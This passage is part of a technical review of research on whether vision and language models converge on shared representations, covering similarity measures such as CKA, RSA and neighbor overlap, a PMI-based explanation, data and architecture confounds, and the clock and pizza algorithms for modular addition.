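The trend partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext and fails on the other four. The failure is not very surprising on three of those four, because the line fitted the original models poorly. The failure on ARC is more informative, because the line fitted the original models well but did not predict the newer ones.

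The plots suggest that neighbor scores have leveled off, since newer models that beat the strongest original one don't have higher scores. A negative $R^2$ alone wouldn't show this. Training for chat or reasoning doesn't explain why newer models depart from the line, because newer models without such training depart from it too. With calibrated RSA and CKA, the predictions were worse than guessing the average on all six benchmarks.

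These results call for caution because the team scaled up only the language side, and the vision model may itself limit the score. The newer models are also open, with at most about 70 billion parameters, so the results do not cover the largest commercial systems.

### Agreement on all distances

To see what the two modalities share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They generated captions of different lengths and compared cross-modal scores with a ceiling, the score that two good vision models reach with each other. They calibrated all scores.

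Cross-modal agreement reached 83–92 percent of the vision ceiling when measured with CKA but only 51–58 percent with RSA. Longer captions increased this agreement up to a length between 100 and 250 words and made little difference after that. Language models agreed closely with one another at every caption length. The team concludes that each modality represents fine detail consistently but arranges it in its own way. They compare this to the biologist von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the particular world each kind of animal perceives.

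The gap between CKA and RSA comes from how they weight different parts of a representation. One can break a model's centered activations into eigenmodes, independent patterns of variation across the inputs, ordered by how much variance each accounts for. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the patterns in the two models, scaled to length 1, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_{i,j}\hat\lambda_i\,\hat\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2,$$

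where $\hat\lambda_i$ and $\hat\mu_j$ are the modes' variances, rescaled within each model so that their squares add up to 1. A pair of modes with 10 times the variance on each side counts 100 times as much, so a few large modes dominate CKA. RSA with rank correlation depends on the order of all the distances, and many distances are so nearly equal that small modes decide which is larger.

The team then rebuilt both models' representations from only their largest modes and recomputed RSA. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three modes and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Those three modes held only about 30 percent of each model's variance but 80 percent of the weight in CKA. CKA fell by just 0.01 over the same range. Between two vision models or two language models, RSA fell by no more than 0.02, so the smaller modes are not just noise. RSA peaked at three modes in 23 of 24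 cases across 12 language models, each tested on single images and on class averages.

Relative to the vision ceiling, the models agree on the arrangement of dogs of one breed about as well as on the arrangement of breeds, vehicles and furniture, which complicates the contrast between broad categories and fine detail. Within a single class, cross-modal RSA reached 77–85 percent of the ceiling. Between class averages, it was 0.79, about 84 percent of the 0.94 for the weakest vision pair.

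The low figure of 51–58 percent comes from comparing all pairs of single images. With 15 images from each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in 1,000 comes from the same class. So the figure mostly reflects disagreement about distances between images from different classes, such as a particular dog and a particular teapot. Averaging over each class removes much of this disagreement, so it probably comes from quirks of individual images. These quirks are a kind of fine detail, but the disagreement is mostly not about how models sort the members of a category.

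### Shared neighbors at different distances

You et al. instead distinguish relational structure (which items are linked) from metric geometry (how far apart the linked items are). Earlier comparisons of "local" and "global" scores mixed the two, since the neighbor score ignores distances and CKA depends on them.

To separate them, they kept the neighbors that two models share and gave each one a weight between 0 and 1 according to how well the models agree on its distance:

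$$w_{ij}=e^{-|\ln r_{ij}|/\tau}.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in one model divided by their distance in the other, after each model's distances are divided by their 90th percentile. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. If two distances differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and practically zero at $\tau=0.01$. The paper applies the same weighting to the links shared by the two models' minimum spanning trees, its measure of global structure.

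Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, the calibrated neighbor score kept 85.6 percent of its original value at $\tau=1$, 39.2 percent at $\tau=0.1$ and 5.8 percent at $\tau=0.01$. The tree score kept 83.0, 34.9 and 5.5 percent at the same values of $\tau$. The pattern also appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models, and with a different definition of distance.

Some of this decline is automatic, as the team notes, because a smaller $\tau$ penalizes any mismatch more heavily. The first two figures are roughly what would result if distances to shared neighbors typically differed by 10 to 20 percent. Whether that is a small or large disagreement depends on how much distances vary within each model. Comparing same-modality pairs would have helped to settle this, but the team did not do so.

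The change in the trend with model size is more informative. When the neighbor score ignored distances, its rank correlation with language model size, computed within each model family and then averaged, was 0.91. This fell to 0.74 at $\tau=1$ and 0.38 at $\tau=0.1$. For vision model size, the correlation fell only from 0.76 to 0.71 over the same range, but dropped to 0.36 at the strictest setting. So larger vision models still agree better with language models under a moderately strict test of distance.

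The claim that relational structure converges globally as well as locally is less well supported. Across the 204 pairs, the tree score and the neighbor score had a rank correlation of 0.968, which fits the objection by Shi and colleagues that the tree mostly repeats information about nearest neighbors. The shared relations that You and colleagues found are also coarse by the standard of Koepke and colleagues, because they used the original 1,024 items with $k=10$. The results of You and colleagues don't show that the same relations would hold in a gallery of millions of items.

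### Matching displacements

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favorable to the Platonic hypothesis. It proposes that models share the directions between items even when they place the items differently. Similarly, two maps of a city may use different coordinates but still show the museum in the same direction from the station.

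They compared 25 vision models and 19 language models as follows:

1. Reduce each model's vectors to their 500 main directions of variation.
2. Whiten them, so that every direction has the same variance.
3. Using 10,000 matched items, find the single rotation (or reflection) that best carries one model's vectors onto the other's.
4. On 10,000 new items, measure the cosine between the two models' displacements, $\cos(a_i-a_j,\;b_i-b_j)$, and between their positions, $\cos(a_i,b_i)$.

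They did this for single photographs and captions, and for concepts, each represented by an average over many examples:

| Models compared | Positions, single items | Displacements, single items | Positions, concepts | Displacements, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and vision | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Language and language | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Vision and language | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

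Displacement similarity was near zero for untrained networks, so the agreement comes from training. CLIP, which learned from captions, and the vision model DINO had almost the same displacement similarity to the same Llama model (0.311 and 0.306).

The contrast between displacements and positions is weaker than it looks. Before measuring positions, the team adds each model's average vector back in. The averages cancel when one item is subtracted from another, but they affect the position scores. Suppose $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two models' vectors for an item with the averages removed. For two independently drawn items,

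$$\mathbb{E}\,[(x_i-x_j)^\top(y_i-y_j)]=2\,\mathbb{E}\,[x_i^\top y_i],\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x_i\|^2.$$

The factors of 2 cancel in the cosine, so displacements and centered positions should give about the same score. If the two models' averages are perpendicular and as long as a typical centered vector, adding them back halves the position score, for instance from 0.73 to about 0.36. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that differing averages lower the position score but still treat the gap between the two scores as a finding about what models share.

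They also argue that training can change one score without changing the other. When they fine-tuned CLIP to classify images, displacement similarity with the original model fell from 1.0 to 0.72 in the deep layers, while position similarity changed by less than 0.05. A large average vector shared by both versions could also produce this result, because it would keep the position score high even if the vectors for individual items changed.

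A single rotation, fitted on some items, still maps part of one model's structure onto another's for new items, which is a substantial finding. The match between vision and language is modest. A cosine of 0.31 is an angle of about 72 degrees, and unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart. The higher scores for concepts fit the view that models agree best on broad structure, since averaging removes details such as pose and background. However, the concept test also used different data, which could explain some of the difference.

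The result suggests that cross-modal agreement extends beyond the three modes where Koepke and colleagues found that it peaks. After whitening, all 500 directions count equally, so three perfectly matched directions would contribute only about 0.006 to the score. To reach 0.31, the models must be weakly correlated along many directions. The two findings are compatible if the smaller modes carry some shared information but too little to preserve the order of distances, so including them lowers RSA. Testing this would require both kinds of measurement on the same models and data, but Shang and colleagues did not compute neighbor overlap or CKA.

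## Shared data statistics as an explanation of convergence

Shuffled baselines and larger galleries reduce the measured agreement between models but do not remove it. One explanation for the remaining agreement is that the models have learned the same statistics about which things occur together and how often. Huh and colleagues derive a mathematical version of this explanation for an idealized world.

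### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

The idealized world is a sequence of discrete events. A learner has access only to observations of these events, such as pixels, words or sounds. Observation is deterministic, so an event always produces the same observation, and bijective, so no two events produce the same one.

The learner is contrastive, which means that it trains by telling pairs that really occurred together from random pairs:

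1. Draw positive pairs by taking two observations that occur close together in time. Let $P_{\text{co}}(a,b)$ be the probability of getting $a$ and $b$ this way. Draw negative pairs by picking two observations independently, which gives $a$ and $b$ with probability $P(a)P(b)$.
2. Give each observation $a$ a vector $f(a)$, and use the inner product of two vectors as the score for how likely the pair is to be positive.
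3. Train until the score is as good as it can be. If a share $p$ of the training pairs is positive, the best score is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{p\,P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)}=\log\frac{P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. The second is the same for every pair, so the learner's kernel is the PMI table plus a constant that doesn't affect which items are most similar.

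The result carries over to other modalities because observation is one-to-one. If every event has exactly one picture and one word, two pictures occur together as often as the two matching words. Suppose rain and umbrellas each have probability 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.02. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.01, so their PMI is $\ln(0.02/0.01)=\ln 2$, or about 0.69. An image learner and a text learner both arrive at 0.69 because all three probabilities are the same in pictures and in words.

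A table of numbers can be a table of inner products only if it never implies a negative squared length for a combination of vectors. Huh and colleagues prove that the PMI table meets this requirement, once a constant is added, if the values for different events are close enough together and each event occurs with itself often enough. They call this condition "somewhat strict" but note that convergence doesn't require an exact fit.

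### When the assumptions fail

Discreteness is probably the least important assumption. If a smooth one-to-one map relates two kinds of continuous observation, the map's stretching factors cancel in the PMI ratio.

Whether observation is one-to-one matters much more. Suppose photographs distinguish red trucks from blue trucks, but captions use "truck" for both. Red trucks, blue trucks and fires each have probability 0.1. Fires and red trucks occur together with probability 0.02, and fires and blue trucks with probability 0.005. The image learner's PMI is 0.69 for fires and red trucks and −0.69 for fires and blue trucks. The text learner has a single PMI for fires and trucks, $\ln(0.025/0.02)$, or about 0.22. The two kernels would therefore differ even with unlimited data.

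Noisy observations also break the result. If some captions describe the wrong event, they put unrelated words together, which pulls the PMI in the text toward zero. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only when observations lose no information and contain no noise.

The derivation also requires both learners to sample events from the same distribution, but real text and photographs have different ones. If writers mention umbrellas only 3 percent of the time, and mostly when it rains, the PMI of rain and umbrellas in text could be $\ln(0.02/0.003)$, or about 1.9, compared with 0.69 in photographs.

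*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* raises this objection and others. Models typically use vectors of at most about 4,000 numbers, while the PMI table covers billions of items. The vectors could reproduce the table only if it had a much simpler structure than its size suggests, and the team knows of no evidence that it does. Models such as CLIP also learn a temperature, a number that rescales the inner products during training, which changes the optimal solution. Finally, the proof covers contrastive learners, but most language models train by predicting the next token.

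Huh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They cite theoretical and experimental work in which practical learners, both contrastive and predictive, learn co-occurrence relations. They also call the PMI kernel "just one concrete candidate" for what models converge on. The derivation is best read as showing that convergence across modalities is possible in principle, and why it might happen. It doesn't show that existing models have PMI kernels.

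### Colors in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colors. For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most 4 pixels apart, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They sorted the colors into a grid and computed the PMI of each pair of colors from the counts. They treated colors with high PMI as close together and placed them in three dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a layout of points.

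For language, they took 20 color words and put each into three short sentences, such as one stating that a thing has that color. They ran the sentences through RoBERTa, which trains by predicting missing words, and through a contrastive model built on it. For each model, they averaged each word's sentence vectors and laid out the words in the same way. They then rotated, scaled and if necessary flipped each layout to match CIELAB, a color space designed so that people see equal distances as equal differences in color. All the layouts were roughly the same.

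The agreement is interesting because the two sources of co-occurrence have little in common. Neighboring pixels often have similar colors because surfaces and lighting change gradually, which has nothing to do with how people use color words. The result also extends to a predictive model, which the proof does not cover. But the study is small, and Huh and colleagues present the match in plots, without an alignment score. The image side uses only a table of counts, with no trained network. Color is also an easy case, since three dimensions are enough to describe it.

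The color study is also a strange case for a claim about reality, because CIELAB describes human vision, cameras record color in a way designed for human eyes, and people coined the color words. Ramidi and Scharp raise this kind of problem for secondary qualities in general, meaning qualities that depend on the perceiver. Their example is a bowl of water that feels hot to one hand and cold to the other. The color study could just as well show convergence on how humans see the world as on the world itself.

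### Statistics of the world or of the datasets

If the derivation is right, representations converge toward a table of co-occurrence statistics. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence and the use of kernels, but argues that the Platonic framing goes beyond what the mathematics requires. It offers a reading based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful groupings held together by overlapping resemblances. On this reading, pictures and words go together because people use them together, within physical limits. Their shared geometry reflects those practices at one point in time, and the practices keep changing.

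Huh and colleagues are less committed to the strong reading than their title suggests. In a footnote, they allow that an "event" may be any variable that indexes observations, even one with no physical meaning, and that the joint distribution of these indices could itself be the Platonic reality. Under that definition, the two sides disagree mainly about what to call the statistics.

A substantive disagreement remains about where the statistics come from. Those who think they come from the world can point out that a vision model trained only on photographs shares no training examples with a language model trained only on text, so copying from a common dataset can't explain why the two agree. The natural explanation is that photographs and text record the same world. People carry umbrellas when it rains, so umbrellas appear with rain in both photographs and stories. As datasets grow and become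 more varied, the quirks of each one should matter less, and the statistics that remain should increasingly reflect regularities in the world.

Critics can answer that the common cause may be something other than the world itself. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they upload their photographs and writing to the same web. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the shared structure might come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers prefer human-like systems and that the available hardware encourages similar designs. They also expect larger models' biases to reflect the biases in the data more accurately, as would happen if models were converging on the statistics of their datasets.

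Ramidi and Scharp also use the example of dragons, which don't exist and so can't be observed. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" both lie near the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents. This is a good objection to the claim that the shared structure represents reality at its most fundamental, which is how they read the hypothesis. It works less well against the statistical version of the hypothesis, because people draw dragons and write about them, and those drawings and texts have co-occurrence statistics.

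They separate five claims that are easy to confuse. They accept that models share structure, but reject the claim that this structure captures the fundamental structure of reality. They take no position on whether models share more structure over time, whether that structure is accurate, or whether it is becoming more accurate. An alignment score is direct evidence only about whether models share structure and whether they share more of it over time.

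Landau and Keren argue that matching kernels can't show what a model represents, because that depends on the function of the model's internal states. Some theories that base representation on function tie function to evolutionary history, which would mean that AI models can't represent anything. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from success and failure can also establish a function, so they don't deny that models can represent the world.

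### Overlap in training data

An alignment score between two models can be higher because the models trained on the same examples, or because the test inputs have a structure that shows up in almost any model's representations.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with the same architecture, task and amount of data, and varied the fraction of training examples each pair shared from none to all. The models were small image classifiers, image-generating autoencoders and small language models, with 10 pairs per setting for images and 6 for text. CKA rose steadily with overlap, both on test data like the training data and on unfamiliar data. The few exceptions were among the autoencoders, and the team attributes them to the autoencoders' small capacity.

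The team also tested whether the task matters when the data stay the same. They built a set of 800,000 images, each combining a shape, a digit and a color, and trained both models of a pair on all of them with different labels. With the least task overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. With more overlap, each learned two attributes, one of them in common. With full overlap, both learned all three. CKA again rose with task overlap. Models trained on identical images can therefore still have considerably different representations, depending on their tasks.

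This result supports the argument that shared tasks drive convergence, but as the tasks overlapped more, they also became more detailed, going from 8 or 10 classes to 800. A model that must distinguish 800 classes has to preserve more of the image, which might make any two such models more alike. Comparing pairs of models trained on equally detailed labels but with different overlap would separate the two effects.

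Li and colleagues summarize their results with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA score. It was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures don't show that tasks matter more than data, because they come from different datasets and models, and because mutual information measures how predictable the relationship is, not how large the effect is.

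When both increased together, the trend reversed in one case: image classifiers trained on two of the collections aligned better on familiar test images when they shared fewer classes.

These experiments show that shared examples contribute to similarity, at least in small models. They can't show whether similarity comes from the world or from the datasets, because even when two models share no examples, their training data comes from the same collection. Two halves of one photo collection have the same subjects, the same photographers' habits and nearly the same co-occurrence statistics.

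Observational evidence on larger models also suggests that training data affects alignment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compared 30 sets of representations from models with up to 4 billion parameters and fitted a regression to the alignment of all 435 pairs. Alignment was higher in pairs whose less-trained model was trained on more text or more images. But newer models also had higher alignment, and they tend to differ from older ones in many ways, so the regression can't isolate the effect of data.

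The paper's study of single words is more convincing. The team ranked English words by frequency and measured the alignment between language models and text-embedding models (models trained to produce one vector per text) on groups of 500 words. Alignment fell as the words became rarer, roughly in line with $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. Estimation error usually follows the same pattern, halving when the number of examples quadruples. The result held when the team used only words that form a single token, or only words of one part of speech. This suggests that models differ partly because each has a noisy estimate of how rare words are used.

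### Varying the architecture

Li and colleagues leave comparisons between architectures to future work, but *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports one among existing models. Three language models that read text from left to right had higher CKA with each other than any of them had with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. Architecture predicted CKA better than training organization or data source did. Neighbor overlap did not separate the two architectures.

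The paper describes this as a problem for the claim that models converge regardless of architecture. It favors shared training-data statistics over a "platonic" abstraction as the explanation for most of the models, but leaves the question open. FLAN-T5 also differs in its training objective and data, as the paper acknowledges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. A single model of a different type is also too small a sample to show the effect of that type.

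*Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. The paper attributes much of the similarity between models to their shared transformer design, which training then reduces. It attributes the remaining similarity to both shared architecture and shared data statistics.

The similarity between the untrained networks can't come from training data, but it could come from the test sentences they share as well as from their architecture. An untrained model gives each token an arbitrary vector, but sentences with many tokens in common still tend to get similar average vectors. Two untrained models will therefore tend to place the same sentences close together. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the 0.612 comes from architecture, because training may remove one source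 of similarity and add another.

### Structure in the test inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity of the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that can make two models look directly related. If two images have nearly the same pixels, the early layers of almost any network will give them similar vectors. Suppose two models' tables of similarities between images each have a correlation of 0.9 with the table of pixel similarities. The two models' tables would then have a correlation of 0.81 with each other, even if they had nothing else in common.

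Their correction removes the part of each model's kernel that the inputs predict:

1. Compute the table $K^0$ of similarities between the raw inputs, and the kernel $K$ of each model.
2. For each model, find the number $\hat\alpha$ that makes $\hat\alpha K^0$ fit $K$ as closely as possible.
3. Subtract it, leaving $dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0$.
4. Compare the two models' remainders with CKA or RSA. For CKA, first remove the negative eigenvalues of $dK$, so that it is again a valid kernel.

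In a demonstration with 20 images, the first layers of two networks with random noise added to their weights had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a network trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After the correction, the noisy pair fell to 0.43 and the trained pair to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. Some of the remaining 0.43 may be chance similarity, which affects CKA in samples this small.

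In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether the scores could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. They divided the networks into eight blocks of layers. In the fourth block, corrected CKA identified all the trained pairs, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28 percent, depending on how they made the random networks. In the last four blocks, neither version identified more than a few percent, so the correction helps mainly in early layers. They suggest that deep layers may depend on the inputs in ways that simple subtraction can't remove, and that networks trained on different classes may really differ there.

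The correction also strengthened the relationship between model similarity and the data used for fine-tuning. For a language model fine-tuned on different languages, it raised the rank correlation between each language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original from −0.36 to 0.92. It had much less effect on the relationship between model similarity and behavior. The correlation between how similar two networks are and how similar their accuracy is on distorted images rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

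The method can also remove too much. If two networks have both learned to detect brightness, which is obvious in the pixels, the subtraction treats this shared feature as a confounder. The method is also hard to apply when comparing vision models with language models. Pixel similarities between photographs differ from word overlap between their captions, so neither is the obvious common cause. A photograph and its caption do share a subject, but a good representation should capture that subject.

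### Shared attributes

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* makes this shared subject matter the center of its explanation. It points out that when two models differ in architecture and weights, the test data are the only thing they have in common. In its account, each object has a small set of attributes, and a model represents the object by adding up one direction per attribute:

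$$f(X)=A\,(Z(X)\odot M)+\eta.$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the object $X$ has, and it is the same for all models. The terms $M$, $A$ and $\eta$ depend on the model. $M$ holds the weight of each attribute, the columns of $A$ are the attributes' directions, and $\eta$ is noise. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

Suppose every object has four attributes with equal weights, the attributes' directions are perpendicular, and there is no noise. If a dog and a cat share three attributes and a dog and a truck share one, the inner products are 0.75 and 0.25 in every model, whatever directions it uses. With unequal weights and some noise, the dog will still be closer to the cat, but the distances will differ between models. This would explain why models agree better on neighbors than on distances. It might also explain why neighbor overlap falls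 in very large galleries, where many items share the same attributes and small differences in weights and noise decide which is nearest.

To test the account, the team trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. On samples of 1,000 captioned images, the sparse features usually had higher neighbor overlap ($k=10$) than the original vectors, especially between vision and language models. With $k=100$, the sparse features had lower overlap than the original vectors. The team attributes this drop to the agreement being local, but the drop also means that the sparse features are not simply a cleaner version of the same geometry. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling also raised alignment for nearly all pairs of models.

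One advantage of this account over the PMI derivation is that it doesn't depend on contrastive training. It doesn't explain why models pick out the same attributes. They might be the attributes that matter most for predicting the world, or the ones that people habitually photograph and name.

### Results that would favor each reading

A direct test would train models of one architecture on collections from separate sources, such as photographs people chose to take and frames from automatic cameras. If calibrated similarity scores between models trained on different collections were as high as those between models trained on two halves of one collection, the agreement would have to come from something the sources share. That would favor the explanation that models converge because their data depict the same world, while much lower scores across collections would favor the explanation that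 they converge because of how their datasets were collected.

Cases where text and photographs have different statistics would be even more informative. On the strong Platonic reading, larger language models should move away from the statistics of their text and toward those of the events described. If models converge on their datasets, each should instead get closer to its own data, and cross-modal scores should level off where the two kinds of data differ. The leveling off in newer language models fits the second prediction, but a limit in the vision models could also produce it.

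Even a perfect match to the PMI table would be weak evidence of shared computation. The derivation specifies the inner products but not how a network produces the vectors. A lookup table with one stored vector per observation would satisfy it as well as a deep network would, and networks running different algorithms can have the same kernel. Defenders could appeal to simplicity bias. If training favors the simplest way of producing a given kernel, models with the same kernel may often compute it in the same way. This is an additional hypothesis about training, and testing it requires looking at how the networks produce their vectors.

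## When similar representations come from different computations

Suppose two small networks both add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. They could be the same in any of these ways, each stricter than the one before:

- **Same function.** For any three numbers, both networks give the same total.
- **Shared computation.** Both networks use the same intermediate variables in the same causal role. For example, both work out $a+b$ and then add $c$, whereas another network might start with $b+c$.
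- **Same circuit.** A circuit is the set of neurons and connections that produces a behavior. Two networks have the same circuit if one can pair up their neurons so that the connections match too.

Two networks can perform the same computation with different circuits, for instance if one represents $a+b$ in a single neuron and the other spreads it over fifty.

### Swapping an intermediate value

Comparing outputs is enough to test whether two networks have the same function. To test for shared computation, researchers can use causal abstraction. They propose a simple algorithm, specify which activations hold each of its variables, and check that the network responds to changes as the algorithm would. The usual check is an interchange intervention, which swaps an internal value between two inputs. To test whether a group of neurons holds $a+b$:

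1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 1, and record the activations of those neurons.
2. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded activations.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. The first two numbers now count as $4+5=9$, so the total should be $9+3=12$.

An output of 7 would suggest that the neurons hold $b+c$, and an output of 10 that they hold the final total.

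*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard score for this test, interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how well the network's outputs match the algorithm's after such swaps. A score of 1 for every variable means all possible swaps have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. To compare two networks, researchers can test the same algorithm on each, or copy a state from one network into the other, as Grant's Model Alignment Search does.

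### Scores that miss in both directions

An alignment score can be nearly perfect for two models that share nothing relevant to their outputs. Let $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ be independent quantities with variance 1. For each input, model A has the activations $(10u,\,v_1)$ and model B has $(10u,\,v_2)$. The only covariance between the two models comes from $10u$ and equals 100, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+1^2}\approx 0.9999.$$

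Suppose each model answers "yes" when its second number is positive, which happens half the time. Since $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent, the two models agree on half the inputs, no more than chance. The CKA score depends almost entirely on $u$, which neither model uses to answer. An interchange intervention would show this, because swapping $10u$ between two inputs never changes an answer, while swapping the second number often does.

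The neighbor score does better in this example. With normally distributed values, 1,024 items and $k=10$, it would be only about a third, because an item's nearest neighbors have to be close on both numbers. But if the first number were $1{,}000u$, the neighbor score would also be close to 1.

Scores can also be low for models that carry exactly the same information. If model A has the activations $(u,\,v)$ and model B has $(10u,\,v/10)$, with $u$ and $v$ independent and of variance 1, then

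$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10^2+0.1^2}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+0.01^2}}\approx 0.71.$$

Model B's next layer can undo the rescaling, so the two models can be identical from there on. CKA can fall much further with more dimensions. If one model has 100 equally large directions and the other stretches one of them enormously, CKA is about 0.1.

A lookup table is a more extreme case of a high score without shared computation. Such a table can store any network's activations at one layer for every test input. Its kernel is then identical to the network's, so CKA, RSA and the neighbor score all equal 1. But the table only retrieves each vector instead of computing it from the input as the network does.

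Attaching the network's later layers to the table would give the same outputs as the network for every stored input. Interchange interventions at that layer or later would have the same effects in both systems. The two systems would still differ in the earlier layers, where the table has no intermediate variables to swap, and on new inputs, for which it has no stored vector. Anyone claiming shared computation therefore has to specify which layers and inputs the claim covers.

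### Two ways to add on a circle

These examples are artificial, but researchers have reported networks with similar representations and apparently different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in this case adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59. In many of these networks, the learned vectors for the numbers 0 to 58 formed circles, with the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/59$. The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency, and a network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

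Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that such a network adds the two angles, an algorithm now known as the clock. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To add angles, a network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points. The attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, makes this possible.

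Zhong and colleagues found another algorithm, which they called the pizza, in networks whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. These networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 10 and 3 on the dial lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling this gives 30°, again 1 o'clock. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) writes it, the midpoint is

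$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Bigr).$$

The length of this vector depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, like 2 and 8 on the dial, their midpoint is the center and its direction is lost. The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Bigl|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Bigr|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

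Zhong and colleagues tested these formulas by reducing the embeddings to a single circle. In a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. With three circles, this network reached 91.4 percent accuracy, while a network with ordinary attention reached 100 percent. The researchers also measured how the outputs respond to small changes in each input vector. The pizza algorithm first averages the two vectors, so a change to either one has the same effect. The similarity between the two responses was 99 percent in the constant-attention network and 33 percent in the ordinary one.

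As the team increased the strength of the learned attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, although some may combine the two. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings. The others used arrangements that the team did not fully analyze.

In this setting, the similarity of two networks' number embeddings is weak evidence of whether they use the same algorithm, because it depends on the frequencies each network happened to learn. If an idealized clock network and an idealized pizza network have the same circles at the same strengths, linear CKA between their embeddings is 1. If two idealized clock networks have no frequencies in common, their CKA is 0, because the coordinates on circles of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers.

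#### Later disputes about the clock and the pizza

Later work questions whether these are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined the original clock and pizza networks and trained hundreds of new ones. They took the neurons that follow the attention step, grouped them by frequency, and looked at the combined input to each group. These inputs should form a circle if attention has already added the two angles. In both the clock and the pizza network they formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance. The team concludes that both types of network use the same algorithm and that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally.

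The disc is good evidence against the simplest version of the clock account. However, the team infers a shared algorithm from shared geometry without testing it by intervention, and the examples with $u$ and $v$ show why that inference is risky. The team also reports in an appendix that networks with learned attention still differ strongly from those with constant attention in how symmetrically they respond to the two inputs, and attributes this to how well each neuron's responses to the two inputs line up. They also acknowledge that some neurons in networks with learned attention partly respond to the sum directly, as expected from a clock.

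The dispute is also about how finely to describe an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention all implement an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, for example, a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine its remainder after division by 91, so 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainders of 3 and 10 respectively. In the approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and several frequencies together single out one.

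McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a network of links, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a queue or a linked list. The clock and the pizza share a computation if the relevant variables are the sets of candidate answers. They are different algorithms if those variables include the result of combining the two input vectors, because the clock encodes the sum of the angles and the pizza encodes a midpoint.

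### Networks that combine permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda asked the same question about a wider family of tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They trained networks to combine two elements of a group, a set of operations that can be carried out in sequence and undone. Their main example was the group of all 120 ways to reorder five items. The network receives two reorderings and has to output the single reordering equivalent to applying one after the other.

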